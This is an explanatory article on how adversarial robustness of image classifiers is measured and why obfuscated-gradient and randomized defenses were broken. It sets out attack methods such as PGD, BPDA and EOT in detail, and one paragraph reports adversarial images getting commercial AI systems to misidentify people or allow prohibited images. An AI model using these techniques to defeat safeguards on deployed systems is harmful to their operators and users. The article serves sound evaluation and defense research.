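# Why stochastic and obfuscating defenses mislead evaluators of AI robustness

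## How adversarial robustness is measured

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone tampers with its inputs. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model gets it wrong. In the best-known demonstration, a faint pattern laid over a photograph of a panda makes an image classifier label it "gibbon", though a person still sees a panda. Researchers reported such inputs for neural networks in 2013, and hundreds of defended models followed, along with many refutations. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed that most papers proposing a defense are soon shown to be wrong, and attributed this largely to the difficulty of testing.

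Much of that testing uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 color photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. Each number is an integer from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1, so a change of 1 in the original value becomes a change of 1/255.

### What the attacker may do

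The tester chooses a way to measure the distance between two pictures and sets a maximum distance, written ε. A changed picture counts as an adversarial example only if it lies within ε of the original and the model labels it wrongly. Without this limit, the test would be meaningless, because an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog and count the correct label "dog" as an error.

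The most common distance is the l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single value. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255, about 0.031, so the attacker may change all 3,072 values at once, but none of them by more than 8 levels. The l2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under the usual l2 limit of 0.5, an attacker can change one value by half its range, or every value by a little over 2/255. The two limits allow different images, so scores under them are not comparable.

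Carlini and colleagues concede that neither limit describes real attackers very well, but they defend using these limits as a minimum test. A model that fails against changes this small will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom, though a model that passes may still fail against that attacker.

The limit is part of the threat model, which sets out what the attacker wants, knows and may do. An attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one, which is harder to get. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model and the defense completely, including the network's weights, while in a black-box attack the attacker sees only outputs, perhaps for a limited number of queries. Testers of defenses mostly assume white-box access, following the reasoning in cryptography that designs leak, so a system that relies on a secret design won't stay safe for long. A defense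 may still keep a small secret, such as random numbers that it draws afresh for each input, provided the attacker knows their distribution.

An attacker testing a defense must also stay within its threat model. Breaking the defense with larger input changes than its designers allowed for is informative, but it does not refute their claim.

### Why tiny changes are enough

It is not obvious that moving each value by 3% of its range should matter at all. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained it with the simplest classifier there is. Suppose a model multiplies each of the 3,072 values by a weight, adds up the products and outputs "cat" when the total is above zero. Let every weight be either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who wants to lower the score moves each value by 8/255 against the sign of its weight. One such move changes the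 score by about 0.0003, which is nothing. All of them together change it by

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

and a picture with a score of 0.5 drops to −0.46. It is no longer a cat. In general the shift equals the limit times the average size of the weights times the number of inputs, so it grows with the size of the picture while the change to each value stays just as small. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and with weights of the same size the shift would be about 47.

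Random noise does far less damage, because the pushes mostly cancel. If a coin toss decides the direction for each value, the typical shift in this example is about 0.017, roughly a fifty-fifth of what the attacker gets from the same allowance. A model can therefore pass any number of random-noise tests and still be vulnerable to an attacker. Training with random noise also gives little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with random noise added, and the networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial examples, compared with 89% for a network trained without noise.

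Real networks are not linear, and researchers still disagree about how far this account applies to them. Goodfellow and colleagues thought networks were linear enough. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, proposed a geometric explanation instead. They sampled the pictures that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to a given class, and found that these spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, whereas natural photographs of a class occupy about 20. A region that extends along nearly every dimension lies close to every picture in the space. On either account, the vulnerability is in the function the network computes, and a defense can make that function's mistakes hard to find without removing them.

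### Projected gradient descent

Against a real network the attacker has no fixed weights to push against and uses the gradient instead: a list of 3,072 slopes, one for each value, giving the change in the network's error if that value rose slightly. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single full-sized step along the signs of those slopes, the fast gradient sign method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for many small steps, an attack that goes by the name of projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step computes

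x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y) ) ]

Here x(t) is the picture after t steps, y is its correct label, and θ is the network's weights, which the attacker can read but does not alter. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label, and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the picture. The sign function replaces each slope in the gradient with +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative, and 0 if it is flat. The step size is α. The projection, Π, resets any value that differs from the original by more than ε to the nearest value within that limit. The attack starts from the original picture plus a random change within the limit. Because the attack increases the loss, the "descent" in its name refers to the negative of the loss.

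On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took 7 or 20 steps of 2/255 each. Even seven steps could move a value 14/255, which is past the allowed limit, so the projection is needed to bring it back. They also restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. This assumes that following the gradients leads to higher loss.

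PGD is an old and simple attack, but it still works on systems far larger than these. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran it against publicly available image models, then gave the resulting images to commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They did not know the weights or architecture of these systems. They made hundreds of attempts to get the systems to misidentify a person or allow prohibited images, and success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

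### Why a measured score is only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model classifies correctly under every change the limit allows. Nobody can check every change. If a CIFAR-10 picture has no values near the ends of the scale, each of its 3,072 values can take 17 levels within 8/255 of where it began, so the number of permitted pictures is 17 to the power 3,072, which has 3,780 digits. Testers instead run attacks and count the pictures that the model still classifies correctly. As Salvatore and colleagues note in defining the term, the result is an upper bound on the true figure, since a stronger, undiscovered attack might lower it. The undefended network in their study classified 94.78% of clean pictures correctly, but its upper bound under attack was 0%, so its true robust accuracy was also 0%.

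Mądry and colleagues' published results for one of their defended CIFAR-10 networks show how much measured robustness depends on the attack. The network is the same in every row.

| Attack, within 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on an undefended copy | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separately trained defended copy | 64.2% |
| One full-sized step, white-box | 56.1% |
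| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |

A tester who stopped at the second row would have reported correct numbers but wrongly concluded that the defense was nearly perfect.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) explain in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one successful attack is enough to refute a defense, so a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A failed attack shows only that this attack failed with these settings. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" for this reason, and they advise designers to try as hard as they can to break their own defense once it is finished.

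Sometimes an evaluator can tell from arithmetic alone that a robustness estimate is too high. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper in which Uri Shaham, Yutaro Yamada and Sahand Negahban reported 70% accuracy against changes of up to 0.7 per value. But an attacker who can change every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform gray, and no classifier can recover the label from that. Shaham and colleagues got 70% because they tested only with the one-step attack.

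Using several different attacks gives a tighter upper bound on a model's robustness, though not an exact value. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, combined four into a package called AutoAttack, which has become the common benchmark. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one looks for the smallest change that fools the model, and one uses no gradients. A picture counts as robust only if all four fail on it. This is stricter than reporting the best single attack, because two attacks that each fail on 60% of pictures may succeed on different ones, leaving far fewer that withstand both.

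### Gradient masking

An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists within the perturbation limit or because the search missed one, and the score is the same either way. Gradient masking is a common cause of missed examples. The term covers any effect that leaves an attacker without useful gradients while adversarial examples still exist.

Suppose the owner of the linear classifier from before hides the score and lets the model output only 1 for "cat" and 0 for everything else. The output is now flat everywhere except at the threshold. Its slopes are zero, and the sign of zero is zero, so PGD never moves from its random starting point. Robust accuracy measured with PGD therefore comes out close to ordinary accuracy. But the modified model still misclassifies the picture with the score of −0.46, as the original did. An attacker can find that picture by computing the steps on the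 original score, then giving the result to the modified model.

That example is too crude to publish as a defense, but Athalye and colleagues found more elaborate versions of it in many published defenses. They coined the term *obfuscated gradients* for gradient masking that results from a defense's design. The gradients may be missing or wrong, vary at random, or vanish or explode over a very long computation. They examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and attacks adapted to each defense broke six of them completely and the other partially.

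### Adversarial training, the baseline that held

The strongest survivor of that review was adversarial training, which makes no attempt to hide anything. Goodfellow and colleagues had made it practical in 2014, and Mądry and colleagues turned it into a two-level optimization problem:

minimize over θ: E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attack, which searches for the permitted change δ that most increases the loss on each training picture x with label y. The outer part is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights θ to minimize the average loss E[…] on the changed pictures. In practice, the trainer runs PGD against the current network, updates the weights on the resulting pictures, and repeats.

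What the network learns depends on the quality of the inner attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained with the one-step method and reduced the error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they also used the one-step method to generate the test examples. Mądry and colleagues later found that, at larger perturbation limits, networks trained this way overfit to the narrow set of examples that one step produces and show no robustness to PGD.

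Adversarial training with PGD held up when outsiders tested it. Athalye and colleagues attacked it on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031 and left it with 47% accuracy, close to the 45.8% its designers had reported. Such close agreement from a team trying to break the defense is about the best evidence this field can offer without a mathematical proof. However, the network still misclassified more than half of the attacked pictures. Its accuracy on clean pictures was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Training against l-infinity changes also gives only limited protection under other distances. *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense* (2024), a re-test of a later proposal, still describes adversarial training as the exception among empirical defenses of its kind, the rest of which "all end up broken".

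Progress since then has been real but slow. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that its best CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 reaches 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy, compared with 99.5% clean accuracy for the best undefended model. Much of the gain came from scale. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% by training on 300 million synthetic images, and their projections flatten out near 90%. They estimate that people do no better than that on the attacked images. About one in ten of these images has changed so much that its original label no longer fits, so 100% is probably not the right target on this benchmark.

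Some reported figures are higher than the leaderboard's. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaces the final layer of the network from Bartoldson and colleagues and reports 76.4%, up from 74.1%. Wang also states that the new layer obfuscates gradients. To get around this, Wang built a special attack on smoother stand-in models, so the 76.4% is only as reliable as that attack.

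## Defenses that make gradients missing or wrong

Athalye and colleagues chose nine ICLR defenses, leaving out two that came with mathematical proofs and one that claimed protection only against black-box attacks. Of the seven that relied on obfuscated gradients, only Defense-GAN partly withstood the adapted attacks. The table gives the accuracy that remained for all nine. The results can't be used to rank the defenses, because the datasets and the limits on the attacker differ. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and ImageNet has larger photographs than CIFAR-10, in 1,000 classes.

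| Defense | Gradients | Images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered, some also random | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Random | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
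| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | Usable | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Usable | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The cascade adversarial training paper had already tested the defense with a strong attack and claimed only 16%, so the 15% in the last row is not a break.

Shattered gradients are gradients that do not exist or are incorrect. They can come from an operation with no useful slope, such as rounding, or from arithmetic that produces a number too small for the computer to store. The best-known early case was an arithmetic failure in a defense with no rounding step.

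### Defensive distillation

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of class i, and T is the temperature. T is normally 1, and raising it spreads the probabilities more evenly. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues used temperature to build a defense in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). They trained a network at a high temperature, up to 100, and recorded its probabilities for each training picture. They then trained a second network with the same architecture to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature. After training, they set the second network's temperature back to 1.

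The defense seemed to work well when Papernot and colleagues tested it with an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount to get a chosen wrong label. The attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, and accuracy on clean pictures barely changed. They also found that at temperature 100, 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures had an average gradient below 10^-40, compared with 8 for the ordinary network.

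Papernot and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had become smoother, meaning that its output changed less around each picture. They reasoned that dividing the logits by 100 shrinks every slope, and that the weights keep this lower sensitivity after the temperature returns to 1. But the division shrinks the slopes only if the logits stay the same size, and they did not. At temperature 100 a network needs logits about 100 times larger to give equally confident answers, so training enlarges them. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) summed the absolute values of the ten logits and found an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. These larger logits are no longer divided by 100 once the temperature returns to 1.

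The effect on an attacker follows from one formula. With the usual training loss, called cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to logit i is

p_i − y_i

where y_i is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose the correct logit exceeds every other by 200. Each wrong class then gets a probability of about e^-200, or 10^-87. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 10^-45, so the computer stores zero, and it stores exactly 1 for the correct class. Every p_i − y_i is now zero. The gradient with respect to the picture is a sum of multiples of these terms, so it is zero as well, and PGD has nothing to follow.

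Dividing the logits by 100 before the softmax undoes this. The gap of 200 becomes 2, each of the nine wrong classes gets a probability of about 6%, and the gradient returns. The division doesn't change which logit is largest, so any picture that fools the rescaled network also fools the real one. Carlini and Wagner made this change to Papernot's own attack, along with two smaller ones, and got the network to give the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of MNIST pictures while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same modified attack succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network. They had tuned it for distilled networks, so the comparison is not quite fair, but the results show no sign that distillation added protection.

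A month later they published an attack that avoids the softmax altogether. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they had the attacker minimize

max over i ≠ t of z_i − z_t

where t is the label the attacker wants. This number drops below zero exactly when the network prefers t, and its slope doesn't vanish when the logits are far apart. The attack found adversarial examples for every picture on both datasets, under three different distance measures. Distilled networks did require somewhat larger changes. The average l2 distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, a gain that Carlini and Wagner judged marginal.

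They also repeated the original MNIST experiment, in which raising the temperature from 1 to 100 had cut the attack's success rate from 91% to 0.45%. Under the new attack, temperature had no visible effect on the size of the change needed for the attack to succeed (the correlation was −0.05), so raising the temperature had only made the old attack fail more often.

Dividing the logits does not make the one-step fast gradient sign method work on distilled networks, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain why.

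### Attacking through a rounding step

Rounding destroys gradients more directly. A rounded value stays constant as its input changes slightly, then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

Thermometer encoding, by Jacob Buckman and colleagues, replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each threshold that the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. They wanted to break the near-linear behavior that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. Since PGD cannot run directly on such a code, they wrote their own attack for it. Under that attack, a CIFAR-10 network kept 50% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.031, and 80% when they also used the attack for adversarial training. Adversarial training alone gives a little under 50%, so 80% would have been a large advance.

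To test such defenses, Athalye and colleagues developed Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Write the defended classifier as f(g(x)), where g is the step without a useful slope and f is the rest of the network. By the chain rule, its gradient is

∇ₓ f(g(x)) = J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇f(g(x))

J_g(x) is the table of slopes of g, one for each pair of an output and an input. The other factor, ∇f, is the gradient of an ordinary network and causes no trouble. The product is zero only because J_g is zero. Now, many of these steps are meant to clean up a picture without altering it much, so g(x) ≈ x. The function that returns x itself has a slope of 1, and if the attacker uses that slope in place of the real one, the table drops out:

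∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(u), evaluated at u = g(x)

The attacker runs the picture through the real g, computes the gradient of f at the result, and applies it to the original picture. When g changes the picture's format, as thermometer encoding does, the attacker uses the gradient of a smooth function that resembles g.

For example, suppose a defense rounds a single input x to the nearest 0.1, and the classifier's score is 0.55 minus the rounded value, with "cat" for any score above zero. If x is 0.52, the defense rounds it to 0.5, so the score is 0.05 and the answer is "cat". Any x between 0.45 and 0.55 gives the same score, so the true derivative is zero and an ordinary gradient attack stops. If the attacker replaces the rounding with the identity function when computing the derivative, the derivative is −1, which means that raising x should lower the score. A step of 0.02 takes x to 0.54, which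 still rounds to 0.5, so the score doesn't change. The substitute derivative is still −1, so the attacker takes a second step, to 0.56. The real defense rounds that to 0.6, so the score falls to −0.05 and the answer is no longer "cat".

The attacker still needs the real defense on the forward pass. Suppose the score is 0.52 minus the rounded value, and the attack succeeds when the score is negative. An attacker who used the smooth stand-in on both the forward and backward passes would compute 0.52 − 0.53 = −0.01 at x = 0.53 and stop there. But the real defense rounds 0.53 to 0.5, so the actual score is 0.02 and the attack has failed. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in on both passes was many times less effective against thermometer encoding, and useless against another defense.

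BPDA's gradients are approximate, so it often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients. It also needs a close enough stand-in, so it does poorly against the diffusion models that later defenses used to clean images. Against thermometer encoding, the stand-in was close enough to cut accuracy from 50% to 0% at the same limit, and to 1% at half that limit.

The accuracy of the version with adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the network being trained against a weak attack, so that it did not learn to resist a strong one. The original paper's results had contained a warning, since adversarial examples computed on a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, while an attack with full knowledge of the defense left it at 80%.

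Chuan Guo and colleagues proposed five ways to transform a picture before classifying it: cropping and rescaling it, reducing its color depth, compressing it as a JPEG, deleting random pixels and filling them in smoothly, and "quilting" it from small patches of clean pictures. The best kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet. BPDA with the identity was enough to defeat color-depth reduction and JPEG compression. Filling-in and quilting are random as well as non-differentiable, so Athalye and colleagues also averaged the gradients over many random draws, a technique called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). At the smallest change Guo and colleagues had considered, the strongest defense's accuracy fell to 0%, and the attack produced its target label every time. Guo and colleagues had credited their results partly to randomness that the attacker cannot see. Athalye and colleagues allow that quilting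 might do better against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it works, but this would be a weaker claim than white-box robustness.

### k-Winners-Take-All

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, deliberately broke a network's gradients so that an attacker would have none to approximate. They knew that BPDA and EOT had defeated earlier attempts to hide gradients. They thought adversarial examples might be impossible to eliminate, and asked whether a network could make them "evasive" instead.

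A neural network applies a simple function to each number passed between its layers. The usual function, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero. Xiao and colleagues replaced it with one that keeps the k largest numbers in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k is 2 and a layer produces 0.90, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.10. The next layer receives 0.90, 0.80, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the picture raises the third number to 0.81, the next layer receives 0.90, 0, 0.81 and 0. Such a jump in an early layer's output can change which numbers are kept in every later layer.

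"Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All" proves that in a wide enough layer with random weights, even a small change to the input almost certainly changes the set of winners. It also argues that BPDA could not work here, because no known smooth function resembles a whole k-Winners-Take-All network, and if an attacker approximated each layer separately, the errors would accumulate from layer to layer.

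On CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031, Xiao and colleagues reported 13.1% robust accuracy for their network with ordinary training, compared with 0% for the same network with ReLU. With adversarial training, the figures were 50.7% and 43.6%. These claims are modest compared with those for thermometer encoding, and they were based on several attacks, including one that transferred adversarial examples from separately trained networks. The transferred examples lowered accuracy less than the white-box attacks did, and Xiao and colleagues cited this as a sign that their defense did not have the problem found in earlier ones.

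Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, thought this comparison proved little, because transfer attacks are often weak even between networks of the same design. They ran PGD for 400 steps and saw the loss swing up and down without rising steadily. The attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then plotted the network's scores along a random direction from a picture and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, all within a change of 0.1%. Each gradient was correct for the stretch it came from, but that stretch was so short that the gradient was useless for planning a step.

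So they estimated the average slope over a wider area. At each of 100 steps, they tried 20,000 random changes to the current picture, with a typical size of 8/255 per value, and calculated the estimate from the results. This took about two million trials per picture. Robust accuracy fell to 0% for the network with ordinary training and 0.16% for the one with adversarial training.

Averaging over random changes smooths the whole network at once, whatever happens inside it, so the attack did not need to approximate the network layer by layer. Xiao and colleagues may well have been right that nobody could do that. In their own tests, adversarial training with ReLU had kept 43.6%, so the new function seems to have removed nearly all the protection that adversarial training had given the network. Tramèr and colleagues suggest this may be because the jumps create adversarial examples where an ordinary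 network would have been confident and correct.

### Sabre

By 2024 these failures were well known, and designers routinely stated that their defenses did not mask gradients. Alec Diallo and Paul Patras made this claim about Sabre, which they presented at IEEE S&P, a leading security conference. Sabre filters a picture before an adversarially trained network classifies it. Diallo and Patras described it as differentiable from end to end and claimed that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 29% to 11%.

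Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, broke the published code by changing one line, then broke each of the defenders' three revisions.

| Version | What misled the attack | Carlini's change | CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A BPDA stand-in replaced a gradient that already worked | Remove the stand-in | 0% |
| Second | A rounding function sloped the wrong way | Add a BPDA stand-in | 0% |
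| Third | Rounding to eight levels made the gradient zero | Skip the rounding during the attack | 0% |
| Fourth | Steps along the gradient raised accuracy | Reverse the steps | 4% |

The fault in the original version was in its evaluation. BPDA is a tool for attackers, but the evaluation code applied it to a filter that was already differentiable, replacing a good gradient with a poor one. The authors explained that they had used BPDA to ensure differentiability regardless of implementation details, and acknowledged that Carlini's attack reduced the accuracy to 0%.

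In the second version they added a step that rounds each CIFAR-10 value to the nearest 0.1, just as in the single-input example above. They wanted to keep it differentiable, so they wrote their own rounding function. With the scaling left out, it computes

⌊x⌋ + s − c·x

where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down, s is 1 if x should be rounded up and 0 otherwise, and c is a small constant. The first two terms are ordinary rounding, with a slope of zero. The third gives the function a slope of −c, although a rounded value should rise with x. It hardly alters the output, but PGD uses only the sign of each slope, so a tiny slope in the wrong direction does as much harm as a large one. PGD therefore walked away from the adversarial examples. Carlini called it the most extreme gradient masking he had ever seen. With the identity as a stand-in the slope is 1, and the attack succeeded on every picture.

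He got that result on a network he had trained himself with Sabre's code, because the developers had not supplied one. They objected that the CIFAR-10 version needed a different adjustment, and later released a network and new code. He attacked those too. The third version had appeared to keep 90% accuracy. On MNIST, the second version rounded every pixel to black or white, and the attack succeeded only 21% of the time. This protection is real, since a small change rarely pushes a pixel across the midpoint, but it came from the rounding, not from Sabre's filter. A 2017 paper had reported a 13% attack success rate against black-and-white rounding alone, which is lower than the rate against rounding and Sabre together.

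In the fourth version, the authors removed all the rounding, which they had earlier called a necessary part of the defense, and said this was the code behind the original paper. Standard PGD raised the accuracy to 100%. When Carlini made the step size negative, accuracy fell to 4%, below the 10% that random guessing would give. He doesn't know why the gradients pointed backwards, and the authors did not check the adversarial examples he sent them.

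One of his criticisms was that the paper had reported 92.66% accuracy at a limit of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every picture into the same gray. Their reply accepted this in theory but argued that nothing guarantees that an attack will find such changes. That is true of any particular attack, but it describes the attack rather than the network, and in this case nobody has to search for the gray picture.

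### Saturation by accident

The arithmetic problem behind defensive distillation recurred in later defenses, including some that had nothing to do with temperature. Tramèr and colleagues found it in two papers from 2019 and 2020.

Verma and Swami trained several networks on different yes-or-no questions and combined the answers like an error-correcting code. Their program squeezed each answer into the range from 0 to 1, took its logarithm, applied the softmax, and took a logarithm again to compute the loss. Each of these operations can lose the small differences that make up a gradient when run on a computer, even though some of them cancel out mathematically. Tramèr and colleagues removed the squeezing and the first logarithm and used a loss based on logits. Accuracy against perturbations of up to 0.031 fell from a claimed 57% to under 20%, and repeated attacks aimed at each wrong label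 in turn brought it below 5%.

The other defense, by Pang and colleagues, replaced the usual training loss. Its largest logit was typically near 0 and the rest near −200, the same gap as in the distillation example. This time, dividing the logits by a constant helped the attack only a little, lowering accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 24% to 18%. The network chose its label by finding which of ten fixed points was nearest to its internal description of the picture. When Tramèr and colleagues had the attack minimize that distance directly, accuracy fell below 0.5%. So saturated arithmetic was part of the problem, but the attack had also been maximizing a loss that poorly matched how the network chose labels.

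Saturation can occur without a defense. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained six ordinary classifiers to decide whether a bubble on a scanned ballot is blank or filled in, as vote-counting machines in the United States do. The task is easy, and the networks became extremely confident. One of them, a standard image network called ResNet-20, was trained on clearly blank and clearly filled bubbles. When they ran PGD against it on 1,000 pictures, the gradient at the first step was zero for every picture.

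They traced the cause by hand, using a version of the network trained on harder marks. For one picture the two logits were 49.2 and −48.6, which should give the wrong class a probability of about 3 × 10^-43. That is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to hold at full precision, and it came out as zero. For a similar-looking picture the logits were 18.5 and −18.1, so the wrong class got a probability of about 10^-16 and the gradient was not lost. Graphics processors often use a less precise number format to save time, which can make such zeros more common.

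Mahmood and colleagues then attacked the networks with AutoAttack's version of PGD, once with the cross-entropy loss and once with the difference between the two logits, which is essentially the remedy from 2016. At a limit of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace a blank bubble with a filled one, the first ResNet-20 kept 100% accuracy under cross-entropy but had 0% under the logit difference. At 8/255 it kept 100% under both losses, and at 32/255 it still had 92.1% under the logit difference. Judging by these attacks, the network withstood small changes quite well, and its zero gradients had hidden only its weakness to larger ones.

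The other ResNet-20 was also trained on ambiguous marks, as a real vote counter would have to be. When the attack used cross-entropy loss, the model kept 16.8% accuracy at 4/255 but 64.7% at 16/255, even though the larger limit gives the attacker more freedom. When the attack used the logit difference, accuracy was 0% at every limit tested.

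## Defenses that randomize the input or the network

Some defenses transform each picture at random before the network classifies it, and others switch off random parts of the network. An attacker can still compute a correct gradient for one random draw, but the next prediction uses another draw and therefore a different function. Athalye and colleagues call these stochastic gradients.

### Averaging over the randomness

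PGD uses only the sign of the loss's slope with respect to each of the 3,072 color values in a CIFAR-10 picture. A randomized defense makes that slope vary from draw to draw. If the slopes for one color value follow a bell curve with a positive mean and a standard deviation five times that mean, a single draw gives the right sign 58% of the time. Averaging several draws is more reliable, because the standard deviation of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of draws. Averaging ten draws gives the right sign 74% of the time, and averaging a hundred gives it 98% of the time.

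This averaging is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), and it rests on an identity:

∇ₓ E_t[ L(f(t(x)), y) ] = E_t[ ∇ₓ L(f(t(x)), y) ]

Here t is the random transformation and E_t is the average over all its possible draws. The two sides are equal as long as the picture does not affect how likely each draw is, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. The attacker wants the left side, which gives the direction that raises the average loss of the random classifier, and can estimate it from the right side by averaging the gradients for a few draws.

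Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, devised EOT to attack physical objects, where the randomness comes from the camera angle, the lighting and the printer. They 3D-printed a turtle with an adversarial pattern, and a standard ImageNet network labeled it "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs and "turtle" in 2. They also noted that a wider range of transformations generally forces the attacker to make a larger change. Randomness could therefore give some real protection, and evaluators need to measure how much of it remains for each defense when the attacker averages over the random choices.

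Published evaluations typically use about 10 to 30 draws per step, according to *Stochastic Security* (2020). In the example above, that many draws would give the right sign 74% to 86% of the time. An evaluator needs more draws when they disagree more strongly, and so has to measure the disagreement for each defense.

### Random resizing and padding

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a defense that resizes each ImageNet picture from 299 by 299 pixels to a random size of up to 330 by 330, then pads it with zeros on random sides to 331 by 331. Resizing and padding together allow 12,528 possible patterns. The networks needed no retraining and still classified at least 97% of the clean test pictures correctly. Combined with adversarial training, the defense came second among 107 teams in a 2017 competition.

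In their own tests, Xie and colleagues let the attacker know about the random step but built the attack on patterns chosen in advance. With one fixed pattern, Carlini and Wagner's iterative attack cut the Inception-v3 network's accuracy to 1.1% on that pattern, but accuracy on random patterns was still 97.4%. With 21 fixed patterns, accuracy on random patterns was 62.9%. The network's lowest accuracy on random patterns, 32.8%, came from the one-step attack with a perturbation limit of 10/255. Xie and colleagues acknowledged that an attack on all 12,528 patterns would be stronger, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible" and doubted that it would converge.

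An attacker can average gradients over a random sample of the patterns. The precision of that average depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total number of patterns, just as the margin of error in an opinion poll depends on how many people are asked and hardly at all on the size of the country. Athalye and colleagues used this method to reduce the accuracy to 0% at a smaller limit, 0.031, and every picture received the label they had chosen for it. They counted a picture as broken only if the network misclassified it ten times out of ten, so the result did not depend on occasional unlucky draws.

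### Stochastic Activation Pruning

In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) put the randomness inside the network. They drew on game theory, where a player often does best to choose at random if an opponent can predict a fixed strategy.

In each layer, the defense draws numbers at random with replacement, with probability proportional to their size. It sets the numbers it never drew to zero and scales up the rest so that each number's average over many runs stays the same. For example, if the defense draws 100 times from a layer of 100 numbers, it keeps a number that makes up 1% of the layer's total size with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and multiplies it by 1.58 when it does. It keeps a number that makes up 5% of the total more than 99% of the time.

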